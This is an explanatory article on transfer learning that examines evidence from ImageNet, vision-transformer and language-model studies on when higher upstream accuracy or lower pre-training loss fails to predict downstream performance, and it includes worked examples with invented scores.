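# When higher upstream accuracy fails to improve downstream performance: evidence and explanations from transfer studies

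## Upstream and downstream performance, and how transfer is measured

Transfer learning is the practice of training a model on one task and then using it for others. The first stage, pre-training, usually needs a very large dataset and a task whose right answers are easy to collect. The classic choice in computer vision is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories that a network learns to predict. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in text mostly from the web. Developers train on these tasks mainly to get a model that can later tell bird species apart, answer exam questions or write code.

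The pre-training task, its data and the scores on them are *upstream*. The tasks the model is later used for, and the scores on those, are *downstream*. Much of model development rests on the assumption that, of two models, the one with the better upstream score will also do better downstream. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, called this an implicit hypothesis of computer vision and pointed out that nobody had tested it systematically. It has since held in some studies and failed in others, depending partly on what was measured upstream and downstream.

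### Accuracy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples (examples kept out of training) on which the model's top guess is right. It suits ImageNet, where each picture has one label. It suits text badly, because many words can reasonably continue a sentence, and a model that gave the actual next word a probability of 30% has learned more than one that gave it 1%, even if both guessed something else. Language-model developers therefore use the cross-entropy loss. For each token in a held-out text, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take minus its logarithm, and average over all $T$ tokens:

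$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four correct tokens in a sequence. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. They sum to 4.61, so the average loss is 1.15 nats per token. Half of the total comes from the token with probability 0.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here $e^{1.15} \approx 3.16$, so the model's average uncertainty was about the same as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order.

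Upstream accuracy and loss can rank models differently, even before any downstream task is considered. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple yes-or-no task in which a model has accuracy $a$ and always puts the same probability $q$ on its chosen answer. Its loss is then $-a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$. A model that is right 80% of the time but 99% confident has a loss of 0.93, while one that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. Anyone choosing by perplexity would therefore pick the less accurate model.

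### Four ways of measuring transfer

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) splits a network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, or head, which turns those numbers into an answer. This split makes it easy to see what each kind of downstream test leaves unchanged.

| Method | What happens on the downstream task | Weights that change |
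|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A new linear classifier learns from the frozen network's features | The new classifier's only |
| Few-shot, image models | The same, with a handful of labelled examples per class | The new classifier's only |
| Few-shot, language models | A few worked examples go into the prompt | None |
| Full fine-tuning | Training continues on downstream data, usually with a new head | All |
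| Zero-shot evaluation | The model gets a description of the task and no examples | None |

The linear probe is popular largely because it needs far less compute than full fine-tuning, though it scores lower. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) gives this reason, explaining that the network has to process each image only once and the rest is ordinary logistic regression.

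"Few-shot" refers to different procedures in vision and language research. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen features from ten ImageNet pictures per class, and their largest model reached 84.86% accuracy. The same model reached 90.45% after fine-tuning on the full ImageNet training set. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, few-shot means putting typically 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt and letting the model continue the text, with no further training.

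Zero-shot evaluation gives a language model an instruction but no demonstrations. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) evaluated image classification zero-shot with CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match pictures with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes it along with one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a boxer", and predicts the class whose encoded sentence is closest to the encoded photograph. CLIP got 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using any of ImageNet's training labels. Using better prompts and averaging over many of them added almost 5 percentage points on ImageNet with no change to the model, so a zero-shot score depends partly on the prompts.

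Linear probing and fine-tuning can rank the same two models differently, so a finding that upstream gains "do not transfer" applies only to the method used to measure transfer. A linear probe measures only how well a linear classifier performs on the frozen features. Fine-tuning can improve poor features, given enough downstream data, so a model with a mediocre probe score may still perform well after fine-tuning.

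### Why developers rely on upstream scores

The obvious reason to rely on upstream loss is that it is easier to measure. Computing it on held-out text requires no graders or labels, and developers can do it at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights during training). Downstream evaluation at the frontier may need human experts or code execution (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*). On hard tasks, small models and early checkpoints also often have indistinguishable scores, such as the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so developers can't use those scores to choose between them.

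The loss also changes smoothly, so developers can use it to detect small differences that most benchmarks would miss. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, compared training recipes by their loss on a fixed set of 100 million tokens and counted a drop from 2.977 to 2.971 as an improvement.

However, the loss became so central because it was predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that when model size was the only bottleneck, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with an exponent of about 0.076. A developer who knows this exponent can predict the effect of doubling the parameters, which multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}\approx 0.95$. A loss of 3.00 becomes 2.85, and perplexity drops from 20.1 to 17.3. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would, on this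 law, take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The exponents for dataset size and for optimally used compute were also small, at about 0.095 and 0.050.

The form in general use today adds a floor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) writes the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from its limited training. Researchers estimate all five constants from a set of training runs. Compute $C$ is roughly proportional to $N$ times $D$, so a fixed budget forces a trade between the two. At the best trade both excess terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula reduces to a law in compute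 alone:

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the excess loss $L-E$ is then close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. A developer can fit the line to runs that use little compute and extend it to a run that uses much more.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to recover the law from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 configurations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) per scale, they saw no law. With 64 they saw a clear but imprecise one, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

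Predicting downstream performance from loss requires a further assumption, and researchers disagree about how safe it is. Lourie and colleagues rely on what they call the perplexity-capability correspondence, which holds that models with equal perplexity have equal capabilities, provided that the pre-training data stay the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports something close to this, since runs that repeated their data many times and runs that trained on paraphrases fell on a single curve of downstream score against loss. In contrast, Yandex's Alice AI team (2026) reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* that held-out loss was a poor guide to benchmark rankings during their model's development. Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between loss on generic web text and scores on hard reasoning tasks, over 18 models. This result counts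 less against the correspondence than it seems to, because the models came from six families and had different training after pre-training, which the correspondence does not cover. Other researchers fit formulas, called downstream scaling laws, directly to task scores without using loss, with mixed results.

### Saturation, equal-loss gaps and reversals

When the assumption fails, it tends to fail in one of three ways. All scores in the next three tables are invented.

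*Saturation*: downstream performance levels off while upstream performance keeps improving.

| Invented model | Upstream accuracy | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 74% |
| D | 95% | 74.5% |

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes this pattern in image models. The upstream score still ranks A to D correctly, but a developer loses the compute used to get from C to D.

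*Equal-loss gap*: models with the same pre-training loss differ downstream.

| Invented model | Pre-training loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2.50 | 71% |
| F | 2.50 | 76% |

Liu and colleagues deliberately produced such models. A developer who chooses among them by upstream score alone does no better than choosing at random.

*Reversal*: downstream performance gets worse while upstream performance improves.

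| Invented model | Upstream accuracy | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| G | 80% | 75% |
| H | 82% | 73% |
| J | 84% | 70% |

In this case, selecting by upstream score picks the worst of the three. Zhai and colleagues found this with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training. A stronger penalty on the final layer lowered upstream performance but improved few-shot transfer.

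Real results show more scatter than the tables. Once a downstream curve has flattened, even slight scatter among neighbouring models can make some pairs look like gaps and others like reversals.

### Comparing gains at different accuracies

Whether a curve levels off also depends on the scale of the axes. A rise from 90% to 95% and a rise from 50% to 55% are both five points, but the former removes half of the remaining errors and the latter a tenth of them. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by means of the logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with the logarithm of its odds:

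$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding a fixed amount on the logit scale multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11. Going from 50% to 67.9% raises the odds by the same factor, from 1:1 to 2.11:1, so the two steps are the same size on the logit scale.

Comparing odds helps check whether apparent saturation is only an effect of the percentage scale. If a downstream score rises from 95% to 97%, the curve looks flat in percentage points, but the odds have grown by a factor of 1.7. From invented model C to invented model D, the upstream odds grow by a factor of 2.11 and the downstream odds by a factor of only 1.03, so downstream performance levels off on either scale.

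### High correlations and wrong choices

Studies of transfer often summarize their results with a correlation coefficient $r$, which is 1 when the models' upstream and downstream scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Kornblith and colleagues' best-known figure is $r = 0.99$, for linear classifiers trained on the features of sixteen ImageNet networks. Because $r$ depends on how widely the models are spread as well as on how tightly they follow the line, a value this high doesn't imply that the network with the higher ImageNet score is nearly always the better choice.

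Suppose that, in a hypothetical population of models, each additional point of upstream accuracy comes with one additional downstream point on average, and individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 1 point. If upstream accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between upstream and downstream accuracy is $r = 3/\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 0.95$. Among models with an upstream standard deviation of only 0.3 points, $r$ drops to 0.29, although the underlying relationship is the same. Similarly, if the scatter is normally distributed, a model that leads another by 3 points upstream is also better downstream about 98% of the time, but a model that leads by 0.3 points is better only about 58% of the time. Developers mostly face comparisons with small leads, since they don't need a careful study to choose a model that is far ahead.

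Researchers in machine translation met this problem earlier, with automatic quality scores as the proxy and human ratings as the target. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that one automatic metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 once two outliers were removed. Almost all of the apparent agreement had come from the metric's ability to spot very bad systems. They also showed that a correlation over a few systems of similar quality means little, whether it is positive or negative. On German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies a related problem in text summarisation, where the usual correlation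 counts every pair of systems, including pairs so different in quality that any metric would rank them correctly.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with augmented data had lower loss and higher average benchmark accuracy than the baseline, but the order of the models by loss did not match their order by accuracy. The paper attributes this to noisy benchmarks, which is plausible. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. Longer tests and repeated training runs would reduce this kind of scatter but would not remove a real difference in what two models learned.

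## Sixteen ImageNet networks tested on twelve other datasets

Kornblith and colleagues carried out the first systematic test of the assumption on sixteen convolutional networks, the dominant kind of image model at the time. The networks came from five families (Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet), and their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. The researchers retrained all sixteen with the same settings instead of using other groups' published weights, and this choice strongly affected the results.

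The twelve downstream datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Some have broad categories, such as the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10. Others require fine distinctions between flowers, pet breeds, aircraft or cars, while one covers textures and another covers scenes. On each dataset, the researchers tested every network with a linear probe and with full fine-tuning, and also trained the same architecture from random weights. Training from scratch separates the effect of the architecture from that of the pretrained weights, since a network may do well on ImageNet because its design is better for images in general.

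| Setting | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 0.99 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch | 0.55 |

These correlations use logit-transformed accuracies averaged over the twelve datasets, and averaging cancels some of the scatter on individual datasets. The 0.55 correlation also combines small and large datasets, which gave quite different results. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, the correlation was 0.29 and not significant, while on the five larger ones it was 0.86. Architectures that did better on ImageNet therefore tended to do better on other datasets too when there was enough data to train them.

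### Public checkpoints and four training settings

In the same paper, the correlation for frozen features dropped from 0.99 to 0.37, which was not significant (p = 0.16), when publicly available checkpoints replaced the retrained networks. The public checkpoint with the best features was a ResNet-152 with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.8%. A developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked NASNet-A Large, which scored 82.7% but had worse features. That lead of almost six points is too large to attribute to ordinary scatter.

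Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to four choices in the training procedure for Inception networks, which several other models had adopted:

- The networks had no scale parameter in batch normalization. Batch normalization standardizes each feature over a batch of images, and most networks then multiply the result by a learned scale.
- Training used label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target becomes 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others.
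- Training used dropout, which sets a random selection of features to zero at each step so that the classifier can't depend too heavily on any of them.
- The networks had an auxiliary head, a second classifier attached partway through the network, whose errors also contributed to the training loss.

In the comparison on Inception networks, these settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their effect on transfer with frozen features was about as large as the difference between the worst and best of the sixteen networks. In other words, a developer could lose the benefit of several years of better architectures by adopting settings that made the ImageNet score slightly higher. (NASNet-A Large depended on regularization more than the others did. Its ImageNet accuracy was almost two points lower without it.)

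Some regularization helps transfer. Removing weight decay made both ImageNet accuracy and transfer substantially worse, except on FGVC Aircraft, one of the twelve datasets. Training time doesn't explain the harm from other regularizers. Heavily regularized networks typically transferred better at an earlier checkpoint than at the one with the best ImageNet score, but on most datasets the best unregularized checkpoint still beat all the regularized ones.

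With fine-tuning, most of the effect disappeared. Adding the scale parameter and turning off label smoothing still helped, though much less. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes improved results, but only when the researchers also used them during fine-tuning, which suggests they helped downstream training rather than producing better starting weights.

### Cars and aircraft

Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights was more accurate than training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. On two datasets, however, it was barely worth doing. These are the results for Inception v4, the best network on both:

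| Dataset | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 88.8% | 89.0% |

The aircraft difference amounts to about seven of 3,333 test images, well within sampling error.

Pre-training on ImageNet was less useful for Stanford Cars than for birds, pets and food, because ImageNet's car classes are much less detailed. ImageNet sorts cars into 10 classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars sorts them into 196 by make, model and year. This is a task mismatch, in which the upstream labels don't train a network to make the distinctions required downstream. ImageNet's classes for birds, pets and food are much more detailed, including 59 for birds. A lack of car pictures can't explain the difference, because ImageNet has 12,455 of them for training, compared with 8,144 in Stanford Cars.

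Starting from ImageNet weights shortened training: averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning took 26 passes through the training data to reach 90% of the best odds of a correct answer, compared with 444 for training from scratch. Architectures that did better on ImageNet also did better on cars and aircraft, even though the pretrained weights added little accuracy there.

### Loss functions and class separation

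The regularization result did not show how the four settings had changed the features. To investigate this, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight times each. Their baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities before computing the cross-entropy. The alternatives included label smoothing, dropout, a separate yes-or-no loss for each class (sigmoid), and "cosine softmax", which scores each class by the angle between an image's features and the weights for that class.

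| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Stanford Cars, linear | Average of 8 datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 86.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Normalized outputs | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 85.2% |
| Extra final-layer penalty | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 86.4% |
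| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 85.6% |

Plain softmax had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine training objectives, but with frozen features it was best or tied for best on seven of the eight downstream datasets. The effect was largest on Cars, where cosine softmax scored 23.6 points below softmax despite scoring 0.9 points above it on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the best alternative led softmax by 0.2 points, which was not significant.

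The researchers compared the networks layer by layer, using an index that is high when two networks place the same pairs of images close together. Networks trained with different losses were very similar in the first two thirds of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third. Fine-tuning also changes those late layers a lot, whereas a linear probe uses them as they are. This probably explains why fine-tuning removed most of the damage.

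The table's third column measures how tightly the network groups images of the same class. It uses the cosine distance between two images, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. If $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all images, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

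A value of 0 means images of the same class are as far apart as images in general, and a value of 1 means each class has shrunk to a single direction. On average, images of the same class were 65% as far apart as images in general with softmax, and about 16% with squared error.

Cars show why tight groups are a problem. Suppose a network gave every picture of a sports car exactly the same features. That would be fine for ImageNet, where they all have the same label, but a linear classifier using those features couldn't tell two models of sports car apart. Real networks don't go that far, but the tighter the group, the less information remains about differences within it. Across the nine objectives, class separation and average linear transfer had a rank correlation of −0.93.

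Nine objectives differ in many ways, so that correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. An experiment with a single setting is more convincing. Cosine softmax divides each similarity by a number called the temperature. At a low temperature a small difference in angle is enough for a confident answer, while at a high one the loss stays high until the classes are tightly grouped. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues varied only this number:

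| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Stanford Cars, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

ImageNet accuracy is the same in the last two rows, but accuracy on cars is almost 20 points lower in the last row, a drop nobody could have predicted from the ImageNet score.

Greater class separation can also help. Features with more of it did better when the researchers replaced the ImageNet classifier with a new one trained on 40,000 images. Oxford-IIIT Pets, 25 of whose 37 breeds are ImageNet classes, was the only downstream dataset where slightly greater separation consistently improved linear transfer. The paper therefore describes the features as overfitted to the upstream classes rather than to the upstream images. It hypothesizes that shared classes may also explain why Zhai and colleagues found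 that a stronger final-layer penalty helped few-shot transfer, the opposite of its effect here.

Some methods raise ImageNet accuracy without producing tighter groups. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), for example, raised accuracy without much change in class separation. If better architectures do the same, that would reconcile these results with the correlation of 0.99 in the earlier study.

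A later attempt to use class separation to improve transfer had mixed success. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with an extra loss term that pushes nearby features apart, along with several changes to the architecture. Average error on eight other datasets fell from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17, an older convolutional network, and from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet18. It hardly changed for a small vision transformer (52.7% to 52.6%). Error on the original classes rose slightly in all three cases, as the trade-off would predict. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from looser groups, because replacing batch normalization with another kind of normalization alone made a 10-point difference for VGG17.

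### Images collected for a practical purpose

All twelve datasets in the original study consisted of pictures from the web, often found by keyword search. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether its conclusion held for images that people had collected to solve a specific problem. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to vision transformers, on six such datasets and tuned the training settings extensively for each. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 83.4%. Over that whole range the downstream trends looked strong, but much of this came from the weakest networks. Above 70% on ImageNet, little remained:

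| Dataset | Correlation | Downstream points per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The narrower range lowers the correlations by itself, so the slopes are better evidence. A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet should score about one point higher on camera-trap photographs and a tenth of a point higher on eye disease.

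The satellite dataset is a weak test of transfer, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5% on it, leaving hardly any room to improve. The eye-disease dataset left more room. It came from a public competition that scored entries by their agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect, and the winning entry reached 0.936. Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 by adding training data, larger images and stronger augmentation. A ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, got 0.890 with the same additions. Better training methods were still improving results after better architectures had stopped helping.

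The relationship with ImageNet accuracy also depends on the downstream metric. On the melanoma dataset, ImageNet accuracy correlated more strongly with plain accuracy than with the competition's own metric, which measures how well a network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the earlier result did not carry over because of where the images came from. By a standard statistical measure, their datasets were further from ImageNet than the web datasets were. But this can't be the whole explanation, since microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet and had the steepest slope of the six datasets, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves had almost none. The number of classes is an unlikely reason, because the researchers reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. Training-set sizes were similar in the two studies,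 and parameter counts didn't predict downstream results. A more useful finding for practice is that, for every dataset except the satellite one, a network's average score on the other real-world datasets provided information that its ImageNet score did not.

### Retests with current image encoders

The networks in these studies are now dated. Many current image encoders learn instead from captions or unlabelled pictures, and researchers measure their ImageNet accuracy afterwards with a linear probe. For these encoders, ImageNet accuracy is strictly a downstream score, which developers use to predict other downstream scores.

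ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts performance on ecological images. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 vision-transformer checkpoints on nine tasks, including recognizing species in camera-trap frames and identifying individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average score. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet, though the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.15 to 0.65). *BioBench* converts these correlations into a 22% and a 30% chance that, of two models, the one with the higher ImageNet score does worse on the ecological tasks. If anything, these chances are too low, because the formula is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's. With normally distributed scores, they would be about 31% and 36%.

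DINOv2 and AIMv2 both score 86.7% on ImageNet, but they average 41.7 and 36.9 on the ecological tasks. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms, also averages 41.7, although its ImageNet accuracy is only 80.0%. Because the models differ in training data, size and method, the comparison can't show which of these matters most, but BioCLIP 2's result is consistent with relevant training images helping more than a high ImageNet score.

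*DINOv3* (2025) gives cleaner evidence because it follows individual models through training. Its encoders learn without labels and produce one feature vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. ImageNet accuracy, which depends on the whole-image vector, rose throughout training. Segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, depends on the patch vectors, and its performance fell after about 200,000 training steps. In the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, it ended up below its early level. The patch vectors had been growing more similar to the whole-image vector and so held less information about their own part of the image. *DINOv3* counters this with a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. The term repaired badly degraded features even when it was added after a million steps.

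The evidence from robot control is weak. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) reports rank correlations with ImageNet accuracy between −0.40 and 0.20, but these are based on only four encoders, whose ImageNet scores came from different kinds of tests.

A controlled experiment on models that answer questions about pictures is more informative. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an image encoder on captioned pictures for different lengths of time. In a second stage, they trained each version together with a language model, using the same amount of compute each time. Spending over six times as much compute on pre-training the encoder raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%. But the models answered questions best when the encoder had the shortest pre-training, and an encoder that started the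 second stage with random weights did just as well.

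## Saturation across 4,800 image models

The sixteen networks in the first ImageNet study had upstream accuracies within about nine points of one another, which makes it hard to see a curve level off. Abnar and colleagues covered a much wider range, gathering results for 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, with between ten million and ten billion parameters. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to pass information between them, while an MLP-Mixer uses fully connected layers for this.

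Each model had learned to classify images from one of two upstream datasets. JFT-300M is a private Google collection of 303 million images in about 18,000 classes, and ImageNet-21K has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. The 25 downstream datasets included flowers, cars, satellite images, tissue samples and computer-generated scenes with objects to count. Most tests were few-shot linear probes with at most 25 labelled images per class. The researchers preferred small training sets because pre-training makes less difference as the downstream data grow.

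Most of the runs came from other people's projects. Reusing them avoided extra training, and it also helped that nobody had chosen the settings with this question in mind. But the original researchers chose them for their own purposes, often to get a better ImageNet score, and the ResNets included were only the best from a family that people already knew how to tune. The models therefore differ in many ways at once, and some combinations of settings are much more common than others.

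As upstream accuracy rose, downstream accuracy on most datasets rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and on several it seemed to stop rising. Models with similar upstream accuracy could also differ widely in downstream accuracy, and the best model for one dataset was sometimes a poor choice for another.

### The fitted law

Abnar and colleagues described the relationship with a power law plus a constant:

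$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR}$$

- $e_{US}$ and $e_{DS}$ are the upstream and downstream error rates, each equal to one minus accuracy.
- $k$ sets how much of the downstream error depends on upstream error at all.
- $\alpha$ sets the shape of the curve.
- $e_{IR}$, the "irreducible" error, is the downstream error that would remain if upstream error fell to zero.

Take an invented downstream task with $k = 0.8$, $\alpha = 2$ and $e_{IR} = 0.2$:

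| Upstream error | Downstream error | Downstream accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.488 | 51.2% | |
| 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.328 | 67.2% | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.232 | 76.8% | 9.6 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 80.0% | 3.2 |

Each step removes the same amount of upstream error, but the last step improves downstream accuracy by only a fifth as much as the first.

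The curve flattens like this only when $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and the other constants unchanged, every step would add 16 points to downstream accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the steps would add 11.4, 14.8 and 35.8 points, so the last upstream improvements would raise downstream accuracy the most. In all three cases downstream accuracy ends at 80%.

This matters because the paper defines a task's saturation value as its downstream accuracy when upstream accuracy reaches 100%, or $1 - e_{IR}$. A task can have a saturation value of 80% without showing diminishing returns. The paper prefers logarithmic axes, which make the two easier to confuse. On those axes, the law is a straight line if $e_{IR}$ is zero, and any positive $e_{IR}$ makes it level off, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A developer deciding whether to pursue another point of upstream accuracy needs the slope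 in percentage points, which depends on $\alpha$ and $k$.

### Label noise and scarce examples

Abnar and colleagues argued that label noise alone cannot explain the floor under the error. Wrong or ambiguous test labels would keep any classifier from scoring 100%, but this noise depends only on the downstream dataset. It would be the same whether a network had learned from JFT or ImageNet-21K, and whether the new classifier had one example per class or 25. The fitted $e_{IR}$, however, changed with both the upstream dataset and the number of examples per class.

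In the paper's table, $e_{IR}$ clearly fell as the number of examples rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of eight downstream and two upstream datasets. Three combinations showed little or no relationship, and for pet breeds after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, $e_{IR}$ rose, with a correlation of 0.94, although the paper states that the correlation is negative in every case. It is hard to see why more examples would raise the true value of $e_{IR}$, so at least some of the fitted constants are probably inaccurate.

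Still, the argument is good enough to rule out label noise as the whole explanation. Some of $e_{IR}$ must also come from a shortage of downstream labels rather than from flaws in the pre-trained features, especially in the one-shot tests. A linear classifier trained on one photograph of each of 200 bird species will make mistakes even with excellent features, because one photograph gives little information about how much a species varies.

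### The upper convex hull

Abnar and colleagues plotted each model's downstream accuracy against its upstream accuracy. Because the points were so scattered, they based their main fits on the upper convex hull, which is the line a string would follow if pulled tight over the top of the points.

They justified this with a randomized classifier. Suppose one model scores 40% upstream and 60% downstream, and another scores 50% and 70%. If a fair coin decides which model classifies each image, the combination scores 45% and 65% on average. A biased coin can give any other point on the line between the two models. Every point on the hull is therefore achievable, even where nobody has trained a model with those scores. The hull also describes the best models rather than the average one, so adding mediocre models doesn't move it.

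Unfortunately, a tight string can't sag. The upper hull of any set of points is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Consider three invented models:

| Invented model | Upstream accuracy | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| K | 10% | 10% |
| L | 30% | 20% |
| M | 50% | 60% |

Each additional upstream point adds half a point downstream between K and L, and two points between L and M. Returns are increasing, but the upper hull runs straight from K to M, well above L. An upper hull is always concave, and the fitted law is concave only when $\alpha$ is at least 1, so a fit to the hull can be expected to show constant or diminishing returns regardless of the data. Even a round cloud of points, with no relationship between the two scores, has an upper hull that rises steeply and then levels off.

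The hull is also more sensitive to the number of models than the paper suggests. If downstream accuracy among models with the same upstream accuracy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 1,000 models will on average be 6.5 points above the mean, but the best of 10 only 3.1. If few of the collected models had the highest upstream accuracies, the hull would be too low at that end and would look flatter than it should.

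The researchers also fitted the law to all the points, which is a fairer test of diminishing returns because nothing forces such a fit to be concave. Its errors on held-out models were about ten times as large as those of the hull fits. This is a weak reason to prefer the hull, because a smooth edge is easier to predict than a scatter of individual models. But an average over all the points depends on which settings people happened to try. If they had tuned their most accurate upstream models only for ImageNet, for instance, the average curve for other datasets could flatten for that reason alone.

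### Runs that differed only in scale

The most convincing evidence for saturation comes from Vision Transformers that Abnar and colleagues trained themselves, and it doesn't depend on the hull or on other people's settings. They trained models in four sizes, from about 9 million to 324 million parameters, on between 2% and 100% of JFT for 7, 14 or 21 passes through the data.

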